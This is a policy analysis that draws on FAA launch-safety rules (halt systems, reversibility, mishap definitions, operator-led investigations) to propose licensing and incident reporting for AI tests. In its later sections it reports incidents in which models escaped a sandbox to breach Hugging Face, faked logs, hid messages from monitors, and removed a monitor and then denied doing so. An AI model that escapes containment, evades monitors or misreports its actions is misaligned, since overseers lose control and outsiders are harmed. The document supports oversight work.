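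An AI developer could demonstrate the reliability of its halt system more easily than a launch company can, because it could order 3,000 halts on harmless jobs at little cost. If none failed, the developer would have shown a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. If one failed, the developer would need about 4,700 trials in total to show the same. The tests would have to cover every step from the alert to the shutdown, because in September the shutdown failed even though the alert worked.

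Trials on harmless jobs would not show whether the halt system could stop a model that tried to interfere with it. The FAA requires operators to abort before a failing rocket can disable its flight safety system. A regulator could similarly require developers to end a test at the first sign that a model is interfering with its monitor or halt system.

### What should trigger a halt

Developers commonly commit in their safety policies to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before they have the right protections, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI makes this commitment in its voluntary Preparedness Framework for models that reach a level it calls Critical. One sign of that level is the ability to carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI safety experts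 thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines.

People rarely have to argue about whether a rocket has crossed a line on a map, because instruments measure its position and speed many times a second. But whether an attack is "entirely new" or a target "well-defended" is a matter of judgment, and the company making the judgment wants to continue the test. Actions that a computer can detect, such as an unapproved outside connection, would make better triggers. OpenAI's automatic stop already uses a version of that trigger. It would miss a model that caused harm through an approved connection, so a developer would also need monitors that judge what the model is doing.

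Commit criteria would be easier to copy. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A licence would stop any run that lacked acceptable documentation, just as an unmet commit criterion keeps a rocket on the pad. OpenAI decides for itself whether its documentation is good enough if no licence is required.

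### Reversibility

Stopping a test is different from undoing its effects. How reversible a test is depends on three questions:

- Does the hazard end when the test ends?
- Can people repair the damage?
- Can the operator recall the object it tested?

A rocket's hazard mostly ends with the flight. Heavy debris lands within minutes, although lighter pieces can take hours. The operator must then secure the places where debris landed and dispose of any hazardous material. Hardware left in orbit could explode later, so the operator must also empty its fuel lines, vent its pressurised systems and discharge its batteries.

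SpaceX can pay to replace a broken window or a damaged car, but deaths are permanent, and some damage to wildlife and its habitat may be too.

Controllers can stop a rocket launch before lift-off. After lift-off they cannot undo it, and can only influence where the rocket comes down and whether it stays intact.

The answers for AI differ from stage to stage.

| What the developer is trying to stop | Does the hazard end with a halt? | Can people repair the damage? | Can the developer recall the model? |
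|---|---|---|---|
| A contained model | Yes, if nothing has left the sandbox | There should be little outside to repair | Yes |
| An internal agent with network access | Only partly, because messages, programs and copied data may remain elsewhere | Often for computer systems, but not for secrets that have spread | Yes, unless someone has copied it |
| A hosted public model | Only partly, because users keep what it has given them | Depends on what users have done with it | Yes |
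| Released or stolen weights | No, because other people can run their own copies | Depends on what those people do | No |

A test of a properly contained model is the easiest to undo, because the developer can stop the model, delete the sandbox and start again. Unlike a destroyed rocket, though, a stopped model is still intact. Its weights remain on the developer's computers, and it will be just as capable if someone restarts it or steals them.

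An internal agent is often easy to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, which worked as a way of controlling future behaviour. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions, and gave users more control.

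Stopping a test does less to undo what an agent has already done. Switching off the Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip would not have withdrawn the tip, and somebody still had to tell the police it was false. OpenAI found the breach of Australia's Medicare website while reviewing past runs, after the job had ended. If an agent starts a program on somebody else's computer, that program may keep running after the agent stops. The developer then has to find the computer's owner and ask for help.

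Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's appointments to a new system and has deleted the old records before finishing the new ones. The FAA's rule against aborts that increase the risk to the public would help in such a case. A developer could keep backups, define safe stopping points in advance, and have a person approve any irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message to an outsider.

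Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a halt order works only on the copies the developer runs itself. The developer can ask other people to delete their copies but cannot check that they have, and those people can remove the model's safeguards. The same is true after a theft, except that the developer may not know who has the weights or even that they were stolen. The equivalent for a rocket would be a failed vehicle that strangers could copy and fly whenever they liked. Software companies can still repair the flaws that the model exploits, and the owners of large data centers can refuse to run it. These steps may reduce the harm, but other people will still have copies of the model.

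### A model that can be withdrawn in seconds

An AI test can be easier to reverse than a flight, most clearly when the developer hosts the model on its own computers. The developer can cut off every user in seconds by refusing their requests, and it can often replace the model with an earlier version. No launch company can do anything similar with a rocket in flight. The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's research jobs, but the company says its public services run on a more centralised system with its own means of taking a model offline, as 凤凰网 reported.

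The counterexample is right about recall but weaker on the other two questions, because withdrawing a model prevents only harm that still depends on access to it. Withdrawal comes too late if a user needed only one answer, such as the location of a flaw in a company's network, and the model has already given it. If the user needs the model's help for months to make a biological weapon, cutting off access early could prevent the attack. The user might turn to another company's model, but would at least lose time.

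A developer also has to notice the problem and be willing to withdraw the model. Withdrawing a popular model can disrupt thousands of businesses that rely on it and costs the developer revenue, so managers have a reason to wait for more evidence. During a small trial, customers can keep another system ready, and the developer would lose less revenue by withdrawing the model. These are reasons to offer limited outside access before general release, under an agreement that lets the developer withdraw the model without notice.

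The general claim is therefore too broad. A developer can stop a contained or hosted model more completely than SpaceX can stop a rocket, but it can't recall weights that other people hold. How much a developer can undo after halting an internal agent depends largely on what the agent has already done.

A licence could reflect these differences by requiring the most evidence before steps that a halt order cannot reverse. The clearest case is publishing weights, but connecting an agent to outside systems is another, because its effects could continue after a halt. The FAA does something similar when it requires an abort before a rocket with an abnormal reading enters a more dangerous stretch of flight. Theft of the weights is harder to handle this way because it can happen at any stage, including while the model is in a sandbox. A developer would need strong security for the weights from the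 start of training, even if the test itself would be easy to stop.

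## What counts as a mishap

The FAA defines a mishap as any event on a fixed list of nine. It requires operators to report these events even when a test hurts nobody, because such a test can still reveal a fault that would kill people another time.

### The nine events

eCFR's *Part 401—Organization and Definitions* contains the list. The FAA's *Part 450 Mishap Plan* (2021), a guide for operators, explains each event, and several of the examples below come from it.

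| | Event | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A death or serious injury | A worker breaks a leg while loading propellant |
| 2 | A malfunction of a safety-critical system | The flight safety system receives an abort command and does not activate |
| 3 | A failure of the operator's safety organisation, operations or procedures | A safety official sees that the rocket has violated a launch condition and does not call a hold |
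| 4 | A high risk of death or serious injury to anyone on board or to the public | A large piece of wreckage narrowly misses an occupied boat |
| 5 | Substantial damage to property outside the licensed activity | A fire after a crash costs a public building more than half its market value |
| 6 | Unplanned substantial damage to property that is part of the activity | A failed launch wrecks the pad |
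| 7 | Unplanned permanent loss of the vehicle | A rocket breaks up over a remote stretch of ocean |
| 8 | Hazardous debris landing outside the planned site or hazard area | An intact propellant tank falls on a beach that nobody had closed |
| 9 | Failure to complete the launch or reentry as planned | The rocket releases its satellite in the wrong place |

Most of these events count as mishaps even if no one is hurt. A flight safety system's failure to respond is a mishap even if the rocket falls harmlessly into the sea. It is also a mishap if an official keeps quiet about a problem that put the public at risk, even if the launch goes well. The FAA includes the loss of a vehicle over an empty area because the same fault could endanger people on a later flight.

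The FAA decides whether a risk was high and whether damage was substantial. The other events require less judgment. For event 9, for example, the FAA compares the flight with a report the operator filed beforehand. The report gives the planned path, the points where stages should fall, and the landing sites, including backups. The operator also identifies its safety-critical systems in its licence application, so it cannot decide after a malfunction that the broken part was unimportant.

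The FAA calls any departure from normal an anomaly, and an anomaly becomes a mishap only if it leads to one of the nine events. A light fragment that lands outside the hazard area doesn't count under event 8 if it could not have hurt anyone or disabled a critical asset.

### How soon the operator must report

The operator must notify the FAA's operations center in Washington immediately after a mishap that causes death or serious injury, and within 24 hours after any other mishap. In both cases, it must also send a written preliminary report within five days.

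The FAA advises operators not to delay the first call for lack of information, since they can report a detail as unknown. Telling an FAA inspector at the launch site does not satisfy the notification requirement. The five-day report describes the sequence of events, any injuries and damage, where hazardous debris came down and what anyone did to contain the consequences. It must also identify anything that could affect similar vehicles. For example, if two companies buy the same valve, a prompt report from one could prevent an accident at the other.

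### Failures agreed in advance

Event 7 would be a burden on a programme that expects to lose vehicles, so the FAA allows an exception for test-induced damage. The rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 450.175*, requires the operator to raise the possible damage with the FAA early enough for the agency to evaluate it before the flight. The application must give the test's objectives, limits, expected outcomes, procedures, timing and risks, including what the operator is unsure about.

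The damage is then not a mishap if it falls within the agreed scope and three things have not happened:

- a death or serious injury
- damage to property outside the licensed activity
- hazardous debris leaving the hazard area.

The property condition is stricter than event 5, because *any* damage to an outsider's property ends the exception, whether or not it is substantial.

Starship's ninth flight, on 27 May 2025, shows how the exception works. SpaceX brought the reused booster down at a steeper angle to the airflow than before to find out how much it could withstand, and lost it around the start of the landing burn. The upper stage reached space but lost control of its orientation and broke up during reentry. The FAA found that the booster's loss fell under an exception it had approved before the flight. The upper stage had not completed its flight as planned, and no exception covered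 its loss, so the FAA required SpaceX to investigate only that loss.

The rule does not distinguish between wreckage that falls outside a hazard area and wreckage that lands inside it and drifts out, as the booster pieces found in Mexico may have done.

The exception means that SpaceX doesn't have to conduct a formal investigation, and the FAA doesn't have to supervise one, each time the company deliberately damages hardware in a test. It also requires the operator to predict how its vehicle might fail. If the vehicle fails in a way SpaceX described beforehand, the FAA has little reason to doubt that the company understands its rocket. An unpredicted failure may mean that the safety analysis is wrong too, even if the vehicle falls in the same empty ocean.

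An operator could abuse the exception by predicting almost every possible failure. For Flight 4, in June 2024, the FAA accepted three specific failures of the returning ship: of its heat shield, its steering flaps, or its engines during the landing burn. An exception for "loss of the ship during reentry" would have covered all three and any unexpected failure as well. The operator also holds most of the data about what happened, so it could attribute an unexplained loss to an approved cause. And a failure that was informative on one flight may just be an unsolved problem if it is still happening on the fifth. A regulator could deal with these risks by accepting only named causes, requiring data to support the operator's explanation of a loss, and letting each exception expire after a flight or two.

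### Only licensed activity counts

An event on the list counts as a mishap only if it is associated with a licensed or permitted activity, as the breakup of the Flight 9 ship over the Indian Ocean was. Three weeks after that flight, on 18 June 2025, a Starship upper stage exploded on a test stand in Texas while SpaceX was preparing it for an engine test. The blast destroyed the stage and badly damaged the site, but injured nobody. It would have met the descriptions of events 6 and 7 if it had happened during a licensed operation. But a ground test of an engine is normally part of developing a rocket, which a launch licence does not cover. Unless the test was part of the licensed preparations for a flight, the explosion was not a mishap in the FAA's sense.

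This gap is tolerable for rockets because a ground test has a fixed location, and other authorities deal with industrial explosions. It would be much more serious for AI, because many of the 2026 incidents happened during evaluations or internal use. A rule that applied only to released models would have missed them.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a popular online repository of AI models and data. In July 2026 it disclosed that an automated intruder had carried out more than 17,000 actions in its systems within hours. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI then traced the attack to one of its own evaluations.

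OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The sandbox had one indirect connection to the outside, a service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents took part, and an independent report by METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the evaluation.

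If the FAA's list applied to AI, this incident would count as a mishap on several grounds. The sandbox, a safety-critical system, failed. The models' actions reached far outside the test area, and the test did not go as planned. The exception for test-induced damage would not have applied, because OpenAI had planned for hacking inside the sandbox, not for an attack on another company's property.

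The AI rules now in force or on the way give different answers.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does the breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No, according to the state |
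| New York's RAISE Act | Closely based on California's list | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Not in force until January 2027 |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure, the environment or fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | OpenAI notified the authorities |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models, without a public definition | Immediately | Yes on its face, but it came three months later |

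### California's threshold

In August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports most of this reading. The breach killed or injured nobody, which rules out two of the four kinds of "critical safety incident". A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nobody has suggested that the breach caused harm near that scale.

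The fourth kind, which is harder to dismiss, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception if it occurs during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion applies only to the fourth kind, although KQED and Mission Local both describe the law as leaving out incidents during evaluations generally. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply if the agents faked their logs to mislead OpenAI's monitoring. The episode would then qualify only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it did, and under SB 53 the developer makes the first judgment about its own model.

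An FAA-licensed operator faces this kind of question less often. It does not have to estimate whether a failed abort system has made a disaster more likely, because the failure itself counts as a mishap.

California's reporting threshold did not prevent the state's attorney general from suing OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The lawsuit may establish who was at fault, but it came about four months after the breach. A report within days could have warned other companies whose systems were similarly likely targets for a model.

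### New York, the EU and Washington

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text from the New York State Senate follows California's wording closely, so it would probably leave the same doubt about a case like Hugging Face. Its deadline is better because a company cannot postpone its report by declining to reach a conclusion. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

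The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the authorities. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Hugging Face breach seems to fit the five-day category. The EU allows far more time to report a death than the FAA does, perhaps because a developer may need time to discover that its model contributed to one, whereas a rocket's involvement in an explosion is obvious.

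After demanding immediate disclosure, the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, Hoefer reports. Until that process defines which incidents to report, a developer that wants to comply has to guess how serious an incident must be to need reporting.

The day after Michael got the job, NIST, NSA and CISA published a usable definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. Under this definition, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator imposed, whether or not an outsider was affected. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat the attack as the main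 cause and do not call it a control incident.

The Hugging Face breach clearly fits this definition because OpenAI told its models to hack but not to leave the sandbox. The visa case also fits, though it involved no hacking. This is the federal definition that best describes these incidents, but the practices are voluntary, so as of December 2026 the definition does not require anyone to report such incidents.

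### A draft list for AI tests

A licence for test deployments could use a list like the FAA's. One possible version follows the same order.

| | Event in a licensed AI test |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model's actions or output contribute to a death or serious injury |
| 2 | A sandbox, monitor, halt system or security control performs worse than the licence application stated |
| 3 | Staff ignore an alert, skip a required check or restart a halted run without approval |
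| 4 | The model does something with a high chance of causing serious harm, even if no harm follows |
| 5 | The model damages, changes or takes data from an outsider's system without permission |
| 6 | The model does substantial unplanned damage to the developer's own systems |
| 7 | A copy of the weights leaves the developer's control |
| 8 | The model sends a message, request or program to any system outside the approved list |
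| 9 | The developer ends a test early for safety reasons, or the test exceeds its agreed tools, duration or scale |

Events 7 and 9 differ noticeably from the FAA's versions. Losing a rocket means destroying it, but accidentally deleting a model's weights would endanger nobody, so event 7 covers an extra copy of the model instead. Event 9 is narrower than the FAA's version because AI agents fail at ordinary tasks all the time, and a regulator doesn't need a report when a model fails to fix a software bug.

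If a model gets out of its sandbox, reads one public web page and stops, SB 53 would not require a report, since there is no injury and may be no deception. Under the draft list, the developer would have to report a failed sandbox (event 2) and a request to an unapproved system (event 8). This seems right, because the model's choice of a harmless page is little evidence of what the next model will do if it finds the same hole, just as one rocket's fall into empty ocean is little evidence of where the next will land.

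Monitor failures are more complicated. If the monitor stops running for six hours, the developer has had a mishap under event 2, even if the model behaves perfectly. But a monitor that is working normally also misses some prohibited actions. If the developer's application stated that the monitor catches 95% of them, it will miss about one in 20, and reporting every miss would give the regulator no new information. The developer should have to report misses when the rate is clearly worse than stated, or when the monitor misses something the developer claimed it would always catch. This discourages exaggeration, because an inflated figure in the application would lead to mishaps later.

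An expected red-team success occurs when testers try to get a model to break into a practice network and it does. An exception for test-induced damage should cover this if the developer described the attempt beforehand and everything stayed inside the sandbox. Without the exception, developers would be reluctant to test hard. The regulator would still want to know that a model can break into a well-defended practice network, because that may change which safeguards the model needs, but the developer could report this in its ordinary test results without calling it a mishap. If the model instead breaks into the system that runs the sandbox, the result is outside the agreed scope, even when no outsider is affected.

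The exception would be easier to abuse in AI than in rocketry. A developer could describe its test as "exploring unexpected behaviour" and afterwards claim to have expected whatever happened. The developer may also be unable to show that nothing left the sandbox. The FAA can look for debris, but a model that has altered its logs may have removed the evidence. An AI exception should therefore apply only when there are complete records that the model could not change.

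The FAA's 24-hour deadline would also need to change, because it assumes that the operator notices the event. Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did, and OpenAI took weeks to find the breach of Australia's Medicare website. Starting the deadline on discovery, as California does, is fairer but gives developers a reason not to look. New York's reasonable-belief test partly addresses this problem. A licence could do more by requiring the developer to review each run's external actions within a fixed time, perhaps a few days.

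### Near misses and the cost of reporting them

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that mandatory reporting should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. It notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were attacked and the developers' own announcements. It adds that the EU received notice of the Hugging Face breach but does not require developers to share the lessons with one another.

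The case for including the earlier stages is strong. The visa applications, the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack all came from models that their developers were testing or using internally, and the harm to outsiders would have been no smaller if the models had been on sale. A regulator that licensed test deployments would already oversee these stages.

Near misses are harder to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, uses the term for events that could have led to harm but did not. Taken literally, this includes much of what an AI agent does, since any agent that can delete files could have deleted the wrong ones. NIST, NSA and CISA narrow the idea to events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, but this still leaves a lot to the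 developer's judgment.

The main practical objection is the volume of reports. When OpenAI looked for past breaches, it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. If only one run in a million produced a reportable near miss, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, nearly as many as all the launches and reentries the FAA had licensed or permitted by June 2026. Staff who must read 1,000 reports about trivial sandbox errors may overlook the one about a model that copied its weights. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

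The FAA avoids much of this difficulty because it rarely relies on the general idea of a near miss. Its guide compares only event 4 to a near miss in aviation, and that event requires a *high* risk of death or serious injury. The agency learns about most other close calls because they involve a broken safety system, a lost vehicle or stray debris, which are also on the list. The FAA also counts a "series of events" as one mishap, so under the same rule, an attack by 700 AI agents that exploit one flaw would need only one report.

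An AI regulator could combine these methods. A developer would report at once if a model reached an outsider's system or a copy of the weights escaped, and within 24 hours if a major safeguard failed. It would group minor near misses by cause and submit the totals every month, with a full report only if a new cause appeared or an old one became more common. Precautionary halts that turned out to be false alarms belong in the monthly totals too, since requiring a separate report on each could make staff hesitate to stop a run. Developers could use voluntary channels for information that fits none of these categories. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes such informal briefings from incident reporting, which is a formal notification.

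Monthly totals could mislead a regulator who used them to rank developers by safety. A developer with good monitors will find more near misses than one that barely looks, so the more careful company would appear more dangerous. KQED made a similar point in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, noting that the lack of disclosures from other developers did not mean they had had none. A regulator might have more reason to worry about a company that reported nothing, and would need to know how many runs each company had examined.

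Candour also carries legal risk. Hoefer notes that a report explaining what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Under SB 53, reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state can pass them to other agencies, as can the attorney general, so a developer that reports frankly may be informing the office that could sue it. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly.

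The protection should be narrow. It could reduce the regulator's penalties for a near miss that the developer reported on time, while still letting a company like Hugging Face sue for the damage it suffered. It should not cover incidents that an outsider discovered first, because the risk of losing protection would give developers a reason to search their own records.

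## Investigation by the operator under government supervision

After reporting a mishap, the operator has to find out why it happened. SpaceX investigates its own Starship failures under the FAA's supervision, and an investigation ends when the agency accepts the company's report.

### How an investigation works

A company applying for a launch licence must submit a mishap plan that sets out who will lead an investigation, who else must be on the team and how the team will look for causes. The company needs a licence modification to change these procedures later, so it cannot rewrite them after a crash without the FAA knowing. The FAA's guide describes one acceptable kind of plan, and operators may propose others.

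After a mishap, the operator must preserve data and physical evidence. The FAA recommends keeping telemetry (the measurements a rocket transmits in flight), design drawings, records of design changes, training documents, correspondence and witness statements. It advises staff to photograph and map each piece of wreckage before moving it, and never to fit broken pieces together, because contact between fracture surfaces can destroy the only evidence of how the part broke. For most kinds of mishap, the operator must keep the records, including the wreckage, until any federal investigation has ended and the FAA releases them. The agency does not expect operators to store debris for more than three years after that.

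Investigators often use a fault tree to organise this evidence. They put the loss of the vehicle at the top, list its possible causes below it, and then list the possible causes of each of those. An engine may have stopped, for example, because it ran out of propellant, received a command to shut down, or broke. The team then crosses out the causes that the data rule out, so the method can identify the actual cause only if someone has listed it.

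The tree usually leads to a physical fault, or proximate cause, but the FAA expects the operator to keep asking why. In the agency's example, a loose fuel line leaks and starts a fire in flight because a technician failed to tighten and secure a nut. The technician may have ignored the procedure, the procedure may have been inadequate, or nobody may have checked the work. The FAA defines a root cause as an event or condition without which the mishap would not have happened. It expects most mishaps to have several root causes and most root causes to be organisational.

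The operator updates the FAA during the investigation and sends it a final report with the facts, analysis, findings and recommended changes. Team members who disagree can add a minority report. The executive summary should be suitable for publication, but the rest can stay confidential. The operator must normally make the changes before the next flight and then check that they work and have not caused new problems.

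### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It does not issue licences or write safety rules, so it can criticise a regulator without criticising its own work. In 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a suborbital spaceplane, broke up over California during a test flight, killing the co-pilot. The NTSB found that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not guarded against the possibility that a single human error could destroy the vehicle. It also faulted the FAA's review of the company's permit applications.

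According to the FAA's guide, either the FAA or the NTSB may open a federal investigation, depending on how severe the event was. Under a 2022 agreement between them, the NTSB leads if a launch or reentry kills or seriously injures anyone, or if debris that could have done so damages property unconnected with the launch. The FAA is responsible for other cases and usually leaves the investigation to the operator. SpaceX led the investigation of Starship's seventh flight even though debris damaged a car in the Turks and Caicos Islands, so the condition about property evidently leaves room for judgement.

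When a federal agency takes over an investigation, the operator becomes a party to it and can continue its own investigation, provided it does not interfere. The NTSB depends on such parties for engineers who know the vehicle, so an independent investigation still uses the operator's expertise. The main difference from an operator-led investigation is that the NTSB determines the findings and publishes them.

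### Flight 1

On Starship's first flight, in April 2023, the foundation under the launch pad failed during lift-off and threw sand and debris into the air. The rocket later left its planned path, and the flight safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay. SpaceX said publicly that leaking propellant had fed fires at the base of the booster, and that these fires cut the flight computer's connection to most of the engines.

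The FAA (2023) classified the flight as a mishap because a safety-critical system malfunctioned, the launch property suffered unplanned damage, and the vehicle was lost. SpaceX's team used a fault tree, and NASA and the NTSB were official observers. The company's final report, dated 21 August, listed 63 corrective actions. Some involved redesigning the vehicle hardware to prevent leaks and fires and strengthening the pad. Others added design reviews, more testing of the flight safety system and tighter control of design changes. These last items suggest that the team looked for organisational causes, although the FAA's letter does not name any.

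The FAA accepted the report 17 days after its date. The agency's final review mainly checked that SpaceX had followed the rules on mishap plans, including the requirement to identify root causes and corrective actions. The FAA (2023) announced that before flying again, SpaceX had to complete every corrective action that affected public safety, rather than all 63. The agency did not release the full report because it contained proprietary data, according to The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX can’t launch another rocket until dozens of fixes are made* (2023).

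### Flights 7 and 8

The upper stages of Flights 7 and 8 both exploded on the way to space, seven weeks apart.

| Flight | What the investigation found | Corrective actions | Days from the mishap to the FAA's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (April 2023) | Several root causes, with fires on the vehicle and structural failure of the pad | 63 | 140 |
| 7 (January 2025) | Unexpectedly strong vibration, which damaged the propulsion system | 11 | 74 |
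| 8 (March 2025) | A hardware failure in an upper-stage engine | 8 | 98 |

According to SpaceX, quoted in *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'*, the ship vibrated several times more strongly in flight than in testing. The vibration strained the propulsion hardware until propellant leaked into the "attic", a space between the liquid oxygen tank and the heat shield. It leaked faster than the vents could remove it, and the resulting fires shut down all but one of the engines.

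The Flight 8 ship carried the fixes but was lost. Klotz, in *FAA Closes One Starship Mishap Report, Another Still Pending*, reported that the FAA attributed the loss to a hardware failure in one of the engines. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the FAA had verified all eight resulting corrective actions before Flight 9.

A second loss at a similar point could mean that the first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, or that a different part happened to fail during the same demanding stretch of flight. SpaceX took the last view, saying in May 2025 that the two failures were distinct and that the changes made after Flight 7 had worked as designed until the engine failed. Flight 9's upper stage then completed its ascent, which fits SpaceX's account, but one success cannot show which of the 19 changes mattered.

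Both diagnoses could be correct but incomplete. Strong vibration is a physical fault, so by the FAA's own definition it is closer to a proximate cause than a root cause. The public summaries do not explain why the ground tests failed to reveal it, or whether the same gap in testing hid the weakness in the engine. SpaceX's full reports may explain both, but outsiders cannot check.

### Expertise against self-interest

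SpaceX is best placed to find out why a Starship failed because it designed the rocket, holds the flight data and usually has the next vehicle nearly ready. After Flight 7, it tried to recreate the vibration by firing the Flight 8 ship's engines for longer than usual, at several thrust levels and with different hardware, according to FOX 4's *FAA closes investigation of January SpaceX Starship explosion*. It published a probable cause 39 days after the loss. NTSB investigations commonly take one to two years, and a company that learns by flying prototypes could hardly work at that pace. SpaceX also has a strong reason to find the true cause, since it could lose another ship if it gets the answer wrong.

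That reason is weaker when a fault endangers only the public. A flight safety system that takes too long to break up a doomed rocket costs SpaceX nothing extra, because the vehicle is already lost, but the delay could endanger people underneath. Managers may also be reluctant to conclude that their own schedule or staffing caused a failure. A company eager to fly may prefer the explanation with the quickest fix, especially when the evidence supports only a "most probable" cause.

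The FAA's supervision is meant to correct for this, but outsiders cannot easily judge how closely the agency checks. Florida Media Now's *FAA Ends Mishap Investigations for New Glenn and Starship Flight 7* (2025) reported that the FAA had verified that SpaceX made the 11 changes before Flight 8, while Reuters' *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes* said SpaceX had assured the agency that it had made them. Confidentiality also prevents other launch companies from learning from the full reports. Some of this confidentiality is unavoidable because US export law restricts the publication of rocket technology.

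Operator-led investigation works best on faults the operator already wants to fix. The regulator should concentrate on the other faults, such as a slow destruct system or a safety team that managers ignored. An AI developer has similarly mixed motives. It wants to stop a model from cheating on tasks, because a cheating model is a worse product. It has less to gain from learning that its monitors were inadequate, or that it should have stopped a profitable project earlier.

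### Evidence from an AI test

An AI test can leave a fuller record than a rocket flight, if the developer keeps it.

| Launch evidence | Equivalent for an AI test | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Every command and tool request, with its time and result | To establish what the model did, in what order |
| Drawings and parts records | The exact weights, instructions and settings, and the software that connects the model to its tools | To identify the system that acted and find others with the same fault |
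| Records of design changes | Changes to training tasks, permissions and monitors | To compare the run with earlier ones that went well |
| Debris | Files, programs and messages that the model left on any computer | To find continuing dangers and gaps in the logs |
| Weather records | Copies of the web pages and replies that the model received | To see what the model was responding to |
| Witness statements | Staff messages, alerts and approvals | To establish who knew about the problem, and when |

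Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which has no equivalent in a rocket. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how this can help investigators. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the correct answer to their test, so their actions alone would be puzzling. In their reasoning and messages, the agents discussed a published version of the test whose grading program also checked how an agent had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the continued hacking did not improve their scores. Without these records, an investigator might have looked for a very different motive.

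Written reasoning may still leave out part of what influenced the model, and the model's later account of its actions is weaker evidence than that reasoning. In October 2026 an OpenAI agent removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it had not. A developer should check such accounts against records that the model could not alter.

Repairs can destroy evidence too. In early July, after its agents had overloaded an internal service for fetching software packages, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. This also erased a message board that the agents had secretly built inside it. OpenAI later quoted notes from May, so some record evidently survived. The AI equivalent of leaving wreckage in place would be to copy an affected system before repairing it.

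The operator also has to keep its records long enough to find incidents that it missed at first. OpenAI documented the breach of Australia's Medicare website almost eight weeks after it happened. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might never have found the breach. Keeping a copy of the model is riskier than keeping logs, because someone could steal the model and use it. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, much as the FAA recommends storing unexploded charges from a crash separately and securely.

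Storing everything creates a privacy problem once outsiders use the model. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. The problem is smaller in a contained evaluation, where the requests come from the developer's own tests. For a hospital trial, the licence might require the hospital to keep patients' details and give the investigator access only after an incident.

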